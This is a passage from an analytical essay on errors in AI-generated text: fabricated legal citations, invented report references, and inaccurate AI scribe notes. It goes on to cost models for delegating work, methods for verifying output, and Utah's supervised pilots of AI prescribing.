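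In *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, Brinsa describes a Delaware lawyer who made a similar mistake with real cases. After learning that some of his quotations did not exist, he removed the quotation marks but left his inaccurate account of the judgments in place. He chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, and the firm had trained more than 200 employees to use AI. The court ordered him to pay $2,500 personally and did not punish the firm.

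### Why the count is not an error rate

Nobody knows how many court filings people write with AI, so Charlotin's total can't show how often such filings contain errors. UNC Law Library points out that it includes only people who got caught, and only when the court reported it. Roughly,

recorded cases = AI-assisted filings × share with a false citation × share of those that someone notices × share of those that a court writes about

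Suppose people file 200,000 AI-assisted documents in three months, 2% contain a false citation, someone notices a fifth of those, and courts write about half of the ones noticed. The database gains 200,000 × 0.02 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 400 cases. If the error rate halves and opponents notice twice the share of false citations, it still gains 400. These numbers are invented, and the real values of all four factors are unknown.

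The same problem affects the apparent decline in cases in 2026. Robert reports 462 cases in the first quarter, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth up to late November. Charlotin mostly credits better models and tools. He may be right, but the latest figures will probably rise as he finds more decisions, and judges may have become less inclined to write about such familiar errors.

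The evidence that newer models make fewer citation errors is mixed. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) asked eight successive default versions of ChatGPT to draft legal documents from the same 92 prompts, and checked more than 8,000 citations. About 25% were false with early versions of GPT-3.5 and 1.23% with the best version of GPT-4o from 2024, but the figure rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1 in late 2025. Newer models also cited more cases per document, and less famous ones, so a lawyer would have more to check. The experiment predates the models of 2026, so it can't rule out Charlotin's explanation for this year's decline.

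Invented cases are also over-represented, because an opponent can expose them much more easily than real cases cited for claims they don't support. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) calls invented cases "the simplest failure, not the whole problem", because a dissenting opinion or an agency's web page is real but can't support the same claims as a statute.

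Automatic checkers may shift this balance. Liu and colleagues planted errors in excerpts from real briefs and had GPT-5 look for them with search tools. It found 84% of the planted errors, including 83% of the misrepresented judgments but only 53% of the wrong page references. The published scores imply that only about 41% of its warnings were correct. About a quarter of the citations in the test were faulty; in ordinary filings, where faults are rarer, an even larger share of warnings would be false.

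The checker also found mistakes in briefs that lawyers had filed before language models were in use, so courts can't assume that every wrong citation comes from a machine. When a machine was involved, they often don't know which one. Of the 587 American entries for lawyers, 466 list the tool only as "implied" or "unidentified". ChatGPT is the most common named tool, but that could simply reflect how many people use it.

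### Consultants, researchers and medical notes

Few errors outside the courts produce a public ruling, so whether they become known depends more on luck. In 2025 the Australian government published a Deloitte report, commissioned for about A$440,000, on a computer system that penalises welfare recipients. Christopher Rudge, a law researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report cited a book supposedly written by a professor at his own university. The book did not exist, nor did several of the academic papers cited, and a quotation from a court judgment was invented. Deloitte corrected the report without changing its recommendations, disclosed that it had used GPT-4o and agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee.

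Hale (2026), in *A major KPMG report on AI*, describes numerous AI hallucinations in a publication about AI from KPMG, a firm that advises others on the technology.

Scientific papers are a better basis for counting errors because anyone can collect millions of them, including those that nobody has complained about. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 invented references appeared in 2025 alone. That is one for every 755 references in the whole audit, which also covers earlier years, so the share for 2025 must be higher.

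Yin found invented references spread thinly across many papers, though they were more common among small teams and early-career authors. Moderators and journals caught only a fraction of them. The invented references disproportionately credited scholars who were already prominent, so these errors may distort reputations as well as waste readers' time. The audit checked only whether cited works exist, so it would miss a citation to a real paper that found the opposite of what the citing author claims.

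In medicine, the best-documented example is an audit of AI scribes, programs that listen to a consultation and draft the doctor's notes. Ontario had approved products from 20 vendors for doctors to buy. Ars Technica's *Your doctor’s AI notetaker may be making things up, Ontario audit finds* (2026) reports that evaluators had tested them on two simulated consultations. Nine of the 20 invented information or suggested steps nobody had mentioned, such as blood tests or a referral for therapy. Twelve recorded a different drug from the one prescribed, according to Canadian Healthcare Technology's *Ontario AG finds flaws in AI scribes* (2026).

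All 20 products had at least one problem. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) criticises the province for approving them despite these results. The report also found that 11 vendors had submitted no independent security audit or certification and five had left out required assessments of privacy and security risks.

The number of trials is known here, so a rate can be estimated. If every scribe had the same chance of inventing something in each conversation, nine failures among 20 products would imply inventions in about one conversation in four. But this was a very small test that used actors' scripts instead of patients, and it doesn't show whether doctors would have corrected the notes. The C.D. Howe Institute (2026) adds that the findings apply to tools in use up to the summer of 2025 and that the products are changing quickly.

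### Who had to answer

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" warned that people would take a model's output for the words of someone accountable for them. In the court cases, someone was accountable, because lawyers who sign a filing answer for its contents, whoever or whatever drafted it. Judges have refused to accept the tool as an excuse. In United States v. Farris, an American appeals court dealt with a lawyer who had used CoCounsel, a legal product sold by the owner of Westlaw. The judges wrote that the risk remains "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers", as quoted by Vaquill.

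The professional rules mostly apply existing duties to generative AI. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, issued in 2024, tells lawyers to understand the technology's risks and verify its output. Under the opinion, the amount of checking required depends on the tool and the task, and managers must set clear policies for their firms. In England, the solicitors' code already made solicitors accountable for work that others do on their behalf.

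American judges have also issued more than 100 orders on AI use, some requiring disclosure and others banning it outright, according to *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025). In May 2026 Florida's Supreme Court changed its rules to require verification in every filing that the cited authorities exist and are cited accurately. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) reports that California's bar and Texas have proposed similar duties. The federal appeals court covering Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi considered a special rule on AI but rejected it, presumably because lawyers already had to check their citations.

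Medical regulators also hold the clinician responsible. The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license American doctors, advised in 2024 that doctors remain responsible for how they use AI in treating patients. Australia's health regulator tells practitioners who use an AI scribe to check that its notes are accurate. Ontario's auditor wants clinicians to confirm that they have reviewed the notes, which would at least record who accepted them.

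Organisations that offer the public a chatbot may also be held responsible for its errors. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom the chatbot on its website had misinformed about bereavement fares. The airline had in effect argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this because the chatbot was part of the airline's website.

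Developers have been harder to hold liable for false statements. In Walters v. OpenAI, a radio host sued because ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that the host had been accused of embezzlement. A Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, partly because the company had warned that ChatGPT can be wrong and partly because the journalist had not believed the claim. The ruling came from a trial court and concerned defamation, which has its own demanding tests, so it doesn't settle whether a developer might owe damages to a patient or a client. But it shows that a warning can help protect a developer while leaving readers to check the output.

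When a professional or company adopts synthetic text as their own, they therefore often have to answer for it because of a signature, a licence or a contract. They usually answer for an error only after someone else has found it.

### When the responsible person could not have caught it

Holding Forey responsible was clearly fair, because anyone could have searched the National Archives for El Gendi for free and found nothing. The law centre had less reason to look, since it was a small charity that relied on specialist barristers and had never routinely checked their citations. The court accepted this as a fact about its resources, but a check would still have taken only minutes.

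People without lawyers are in a much weaker position, and they make up most of the American entries. Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford, quoted in Willison (2025), attributes this to the cost of lawyers, which leaves people dependent on free or cheap AI tools. Liu and colleagues note that many don't know a chatbot can invent a case, and that they lack subscriptions to commercial legal databases. A free search will expose many invented cases, but some real decisions are hard to find without a subscription, so a beginner who finds nothing can't be sure the case is invented. Someone with no legal training may also be unable to tell whether a real judgment supports their argument.

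Litigants who represent themselves have no law licence at risk, but courts can dismiss their cases. In June 2023 a court in Maine dismissed the complaint of a man who had cited two invented cases in his suit against the mortgage company Fannie Mae, and ordered him to pay the other side's costs. It would be wrong to exempt such litigants from the rules altogether, because their opponents and the court would then have to deal with the fake citations at their own expense. But the warning under a chatbot's text box is a poor substitute for a lawyer's training, and the company that wrote it pays nothing when a user misses it.

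Clients can suffer for a filing they had no means of judging. A federal judge in New York ended a case as a sanction for a lawyer's false AI citations, which penalized the client as well. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that he later ordered the lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the opposing lawyers who had uncovered the false citations. In New Mexico, a convicted person had far more at stake than the lawyer when ChatGPT invented police testimony in an appeal against a murder conviction. The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal* reports that the state's highest court fined the lawyer.

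Judges can also miss errors. In Payne v. State, a Georgia case that Charlotin lists, invented authorities ended up in a trial court's order. A higher court threw out the order, and the prosecutor was suspended for six months. By April 2026, Charlotin's database had linked 16 judges worldwide to fabricated citations. A defendant can appeal such an order, but has to find the error first and may wait months in prison for a decision.

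The chance of catching an error in a medical note depends on when someone reads it. A doctor who checks the scribe's draft right after the consultation can remember which drug she prescribed, but a specialist who receives the note a month later wasn't in the room, so a wrong drug name looks the same as a right one.

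## Deciding which work to delegate and how to check it

A clinic that introduces an AI scribe can decide in advance who reads the draft notes and how soon after the consultation. Rough figures for five quantities help with that decision, and with most others about delegating work to a model:

- e, the model's error rate, estimated separately for each type of case
- L, the loss from an error that nobody catches
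- k, the cost of checking one case
- c, the share of errors that the check catches
- h, the error rate of the person who would otherwise do the work

If running the model on a case costs m, the expected cost of delegating it is

m + k + e(1 − c)L

If a person's time on the same case costs w, the expected cost of keeping it is w + hL.

### An invented example with 1,000 files

Suppose a firm has 1,000 files to process, 950 ordinary and 50 unusual. All the figures are invented. The model costs £5 a file and gets 1% of the ordinary files and 20% of the unusual ones wrong. A person costs £200 a file and gets 2% of either kind wrong. Each error costs £5,000, and nobody checks the results.

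The 50 unusual files account for 10 of the model's 19.5 expected errors. Its average error rate is still 1.95%, slightly lower than a person's, so a firm that looked only at averages would give it all the files.

| Who handles the files | Handling | Expected errors | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model handles all | £5,000 | 19.5 | £102,500 |
| People handle all | £200,000 | 20 | £300,000 |
| People handle the unusual files | £14,750 | 10.5 | £67,250 |
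| Same plan, but the firm recognises only half the unusual files | £9,875 | 15 | £84,875 |
| Same plan, but the firm recognises 80% and also flags 10% of the ordinary files | £31,325 | 13.25 | £97,575 |

Giving the unusual files to people nearly halves the number of errors and is the cheapest plan. In general, a person should take a file if the model's chance of getting it wrong exceeds h + (w − m)/L. Here the threshold is 2% + £195/£5,000, or 5.9%. It works like the threshold for answering or abstaining, except that the file goes to a person where the model would otherwise say "I don't know".

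The threshold depends on who pays for errors. Suppose the firm bears £1,000 of each loss and its clients bear the other £4,000. The firm's own expected cost is then £24,500 if the model handles everything and £25,250 if people take the unusual files. The firm saves £750 by choosing the plan with nearly twice as many errors, unless liability rules make it pay more of the loss.

People probably also do worse on unusual files, which the example doesn't account for. If they got 10% of those files wrong, the firm should still give them the work, because the model gets 20% wrong. If they got more than about 16% wrong, the model would be cheaper even for unusual files. Many firms probably don't know their own staff's error rate, and without it they can't make this comparison.

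A check is worth doing when it costs less than e × c × L, the chance of an error times the share of errors the check catches times the loss an error would cause. A check that catches 60% of errors is worth up to £30 on an ordinary file and up to £600 on an unusual one. A firm that reviews every file equally closely therefore spends too much on most files and may spend too little on the few unusual ones. If the reviewer also introduces errors into 1% of the correct files, reviewing ordinary files does more harm than good.

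Comparing expected costs means counting one loss of £5 million as no worse than a thousand losses of £5,000. If a £5 million loss would bankrupt a firm, the firm might reasonably set a maximum error rate instead. So might a hospital that doesn't want to put a price on a death.

### Recognising the unusual files

The cheapest plan only works if someone or something can pick out the unusual files, and this is its weakest step. Recognising half of them gives the firm only half the saving. False alarms are expensive too. In the last row of the table, the screening finds 80% of the unusual files and wrongly flags one ordinary file in ten. That makes 95 of the 135 flagged files false alarms, and each costs £245 more than if it had been left with the model. As a result, the plan saves less than £5,000 compared with using the model alone. With these costs, flagging saves money only if more than about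 26% of the flagged files are unusual.

Written rules work well for features that someone has anticipated. A law firm can send every file involving a second jurisdiction to a lawyer, but it can't write a rule for a peculiarity nobody expects. The model's confidence is a weaker guide, given Rabanser and colleagues' results on open-ended tasks. Running the model twice and flagging disagreements helps catch errors that vary between runs, but it misses those the model makes every time.

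Utah has relied on this kind of screening since January 2026, when it let the company Doctronic use AI to renew prescriptions. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) told the state's medical board that the AI must pass a case to a doctor if it is complex or involves conflicting information, and that patients and pharmacists can always ask for a doctor. The rule is sensible, but it depends on the AI noticing that a case is complex. When an Axios reporter asked for a refill of a normally eligible drug, the system refused and transferred the request to a doctor (*Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions*, 2026). The reporter had recently refilled the prescription, so it is hard to tell whether this was a false alarm.

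Sometimes nothing in the text shows that a case is unusual. Drug Topics (2026) gives the example of a patient who asks for more lisinopril, a drug for high blood pressure. Doctronic's system can't measure the patient's blood pressure, but a pharmacist can. If the pressure has become dangerously low since the last visit, the request may look exactly like hundreds of routine ones.

A firm can estimate how many unusual files it misses by having people redo a random sample of the files it left with the model. This takes a lot of work because the sample has to be large. If the firm recognises half the unusual files, 25 of the 975 files left with the model are unusual, so a sample of 100 would contain only two or three.

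### What different checks can establish

The share of errors that a check catches depends on what kind of check the work allows.

| Check | What it can establish | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | A program meets a written specification on every input covered | The specification is not what people wanted |
| Tests | A program works on the inputs tried | Failures on other inputs |
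| Source lookup | A source exists and supports the claim | A more important source that the document leaves out |
| Expert review | The reasoning looks sound to someone qualified | Errors the expert would also make |
| Later outcomes | What happened after the decision | What would have happened otherwise |

Formal proof gives the strongest guarantee, and language models have made it much less work. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude, in collaboration with the company Theorem, proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. The libraries already had fuzz tests, which run software on many automatically generated inputs and check for crashes. The researchers turned what each test checks into a mathematical statement that the compiled program exits normally, with no crash or memory error, for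 any input under 64 megabytes. Claude then wrote the proof, and the proof checker Rocq verified it.

A fuzz test can try only a tiny fraction of those inputs, while the proof covers them all. The work took a few weeks and covered 239 test programs, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). It also exposed hundreds of errors that fuzz testing had missed, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026, in Russian). For comparison, verifying seL4, an operating system kernel of about 8,700 lines, took years of expert work.

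Kleppmann points out in *Prediction* (2025) that how often the model is wrong hardly matters, because the checker rejects invalid proofs. In the formula above, c is then practically 1 for errors in the proof.

A proof guarantees only the statement it proves. Anthropic's proofs assume a single-threaded program running in a simplified model of a processor and of the Linux operating system. They don't rule out other kinds of bug, so a program can exit normally and still give the wrong answer. In *who watches the watchers*, the blogger kirancodes quotes a main theorem about lean-zip, a compression program that AI agents wrote and proved correct. The theorem states that compressing less than a gigabyte of data and then decompressing it returns the original. A program that never made a file smaller could also satisfy that theorem.

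A language model may also write the statement wrongly. In an example from Tolmach and Klaus's *The proof is in the spec* (2026), an AI tool had to translate a deliberately false claim into formal language: if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51 (the correct figure is 5 × 9 = 45). The tool specified that x was a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, and in logic anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false claim became provable. In another study they cite, the software accepted 89.5% of an AI agent's formal statements, but only 60.5% had the intended meaning. Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in stressing the need for experts, but the example is easy to check by hand.

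Somebody therefore has to read the specification, though that is much less work than reading the proof. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) verified security properties of the code behind the messaging app Signal. Their AI agents generated about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust.

Tests take less work than proofs, but a flawed program can pass them more easily. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) notes that when software breaks an implicit rule about how it should behave, the bug rarely triggers the failures that automated tools detect. In *Stochastic Flocks and the Critical Problem of 'Useful' AI*, Salvaggio (2026) gives the example of a single man who uses AI to write a household finance calculator. A value fixed in the code suits his circumstances, but a single mother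 who uses the same program ends up with overdraft fees. The program would have passed a test on the man's own accounts.

Source lookup suits research memos, but the person checking has to read the source as well as find it. For example, Salvaggio's essay states that hallucinations are "mathematically impossible to eliminate" and links to *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, by Kalai and colleagues. The link works, but the paper shows that a model can avoid hallucinating by abstaining.

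Expert review can cover judgement as well as facts, but reviewers' attention fades and they may share the model's mistakes. It is also expensive, and delegation saves nothing if a lawyer needs as long to check an answer as to write one.

For some decisions, the only real test is what happens later, and even that may be hard to interpret. For example, a lawyer who advises a client to settle never learns what the court would have awarded. Outcomes come too late to prevent the error that caused them, but they can improve the estimate of e for later cases if someone records them.

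### Work that is hard to check

Models also seem to do worse on work that is harder to check. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily verified results and on open-ended ones. In their first tests of whether agents can do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers that leading agents produced. These results are early, and the researchers plan to repeat the tests with newer models. METR's results on tasks that require judgement suggested a similar pattern.

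On open-ended work, the model makes more errors, and each check takes longer and catches a smaller share of them. The error rate is also uncertain, because measuring it requires the same slow checks. An estimate from a benchmark of well-defined tasks will usually be too low.

Many jobs contain both kinds of work, and a firm can delegate them separately. In a memo on whether to settle a claim, software can check the dates and the arithmetic, and a trainee can look up the citations. A partner who knows the client should decide whether to settle, and can spend longer on that decision if someone reliable has already checked the rest.

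### Bender's criteria and the cost of refusing

Bender would delegate far less. Bender (2023), in *ChatGPT in a Medical Setting*, a lecture for Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children, set out criteria for a good use of synthetic text:

- Only the form of the language matters, or someone can thoroughly vet the content efficiently and effectively.
- The text's fluency and apparent coherence would not mislead anyone.
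- Someone can identify and filter out harmful biases and hateful content.
- The work does not need to be original, which keeps the risk of plagiarism low.
- Someone manages the privacy of any data sent to the system.
- The developer used fair labour practices and did not steal its data.

For safe use, she also wanted clear documentation of the training data, thorough testing for the intended purpose, and a version that won't change without notice. Users should clearly label synthetic text, and a person or organisation should be accountable for it.

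She then rated possible uses by doctors and other providers. A question mark is her own:

| Use | Can verify accuracy | Have time to do so |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic transcription | yes | ? |
| Discharge summaries | yes | ? |
| Descriptions of test results | yes | no |
| Summary of a patient's visit | ? | no |
| Machine translation | no | no |

She answered "no" to verifying accuracy for diagnostic assistants used by either doctors or patients. The only patient use she rated well was an interface to a database of vetted information. She concluded that vetting a model's output takes so much time and expertise that it is "almost never useful in a high-stakes setting".

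Her last column corresponds to k in the calculation, and she was right to ask about it in 2023, when many people discussed only accuracy. But she gave no figures for how long vetting takes, and her criteria don't include the error rate of the person who would otherwise do the work. In the invented example, nobody vets the ordinary files, so delegating them fails her test. But if the firm followed her test and gave every file to people, it would pay more than four times as much and make 20 errors instead of 10.5, which would harm patients if the errors were missed diagnoses.

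Kapoor and colleagues similarly criticize people who treat existing institutions as fixed. They cite resistance to self-driving cars, which they describe as safer than human drivers, and bans on legal advice from AI. Someone who can't afford a lawyer may have no way to get legal advice except from a chatbot.

The argument that refusing a tool leads to deaths depends on how the tool's error rate compares with people's. A tool that makes fewer errors than people in a test may not do so in use, as Bean and colleagues' trial with members of the public showed. The argument therefore needs both error rates for the same kind of patient, with the tool's rate measured when the people who would actually use it are using it.

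Bender (2023) made a bolder claim about search in an earlier talk, *ChatGP-why*, calling a language model "arguably more dangerous at 95% accurate than 70%", presumably because people stop checking a system that is nearly always right. This is unlikely to hold for a fixed set of questions. Even if users of the better system check nothing, they accept errors on only 5% of questions. Users of the worse system would have to catch five-sixths of its errors to do as well. Her claim is more plausible if people ask the better system many more questions, or trust it with more serious ones.

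### Loosening oversight in Utah

Utah is trying to settle such questions through supervised experience. In October 2026 it began a pilot in which an AI system from the company Nolla Health issues new prescriptions for acne. A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). The pilot lasts a year and covers only treatments that patients apply to the skin (Sunil, 2026, *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*), which keeps L fairly low.

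The Doctronic pilot has a similar design but covers drugs for chronic conditions. According to Healthesystems, a doctor reviews the first 250 patients' renewals before they go to the pharmacy and the next 1,000 patients' renewals afterwards. The state justifies the pilot by pointing to the harm of doing nothing. The announcement, published by Utah Policy as *Utah and Doctronic announce groundbreaking partnership for AI prescription medication renewals*, describes patients' failure to take their medication as one of the largest causes of preventable harm.

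Doctronic says its system matches doctors' treatment plans 99% of the time (Deseret News, 2026). That average has the same weakness as the one for the 1,000 files. If 5% of patients are unusual, the system could disagree with doctors on one in five of those patients and still match 99% overall.

In April, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter asking the state to suspend the Doctronic agreement, according to KSL's *Should AI be allowed to renew prescriptions?*. They had learned of the agreement only after the service was available. The state replied that such agreements test whether a company can use AI safely enough to deserve temporary relief from the rules. Oversight has not loosened automatically, and as of June a practitioner still had to authorise every Doctronic renewal, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation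 Agreement*.

A test on 100 or 500 patients can miss a rare, serious error. If the system makes such an error with probability p, the chance of seeing none in n patients is (1 − p)^n. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After n patients without a serious error, one can be 95% confident that the true rate is below roughly 3/n, which is 3% for 100 patients and 0.6% for 500.

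| Patients without a serious error | Upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 250 | 1.2% |
| 500 | 0.6% |
| 1,250 | 0.24% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

The bound is the highest error rate that fits the record reasonably well, and the true rate may be far lower. But a system that made a serious error with one patient in 1,000 would have a 90% chance of a clean record after 100 patients and a 61% chance after 500. That may be acceptable for acne creams, but 500 clean cases would be weak grounds for ending review when a drug can kill at the wrong dose.

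The record provides even less evidence about unusual patients. If they make up 5% of the total, 500 patients include only about 25 of them, and 25 cases without an error are compatible with an error rate of up to 11%. Counting cases separately for each type of patient would therefore be better. The Doctronic pilot comes closer to this, since doctors must review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of drug, according to Axios.

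The rule also holds only if reviewers notice every serious error. If they notice only 60%, the upper bound after 500 patients rises from 0.6% to 1%. Reviewers can't find some errors from the file at all, such as mistaking another rash for acne because the patient described it badly.

No newly qualified doctor has treated 30,000 patients under supervision, but it makes sense to test a widely used system more extensively because a fault in it can affect everyone who relies on it. A doctor's mistaken habit affects only her own patients. Regulators also know much more about the mistakes that new doctors make.

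Bender's condition about a stable version matters a great deal here because if Nolla replaced the underlying model after the 500th patient, the clean record would describe a system no longer in use. The company could keep the 500 reviewed cases, add several hundred difficult ones, and run every new version on them before release. Doctors would still need to review the new version's first real patients, because a stored case contains only what someone thought to ask at the time.
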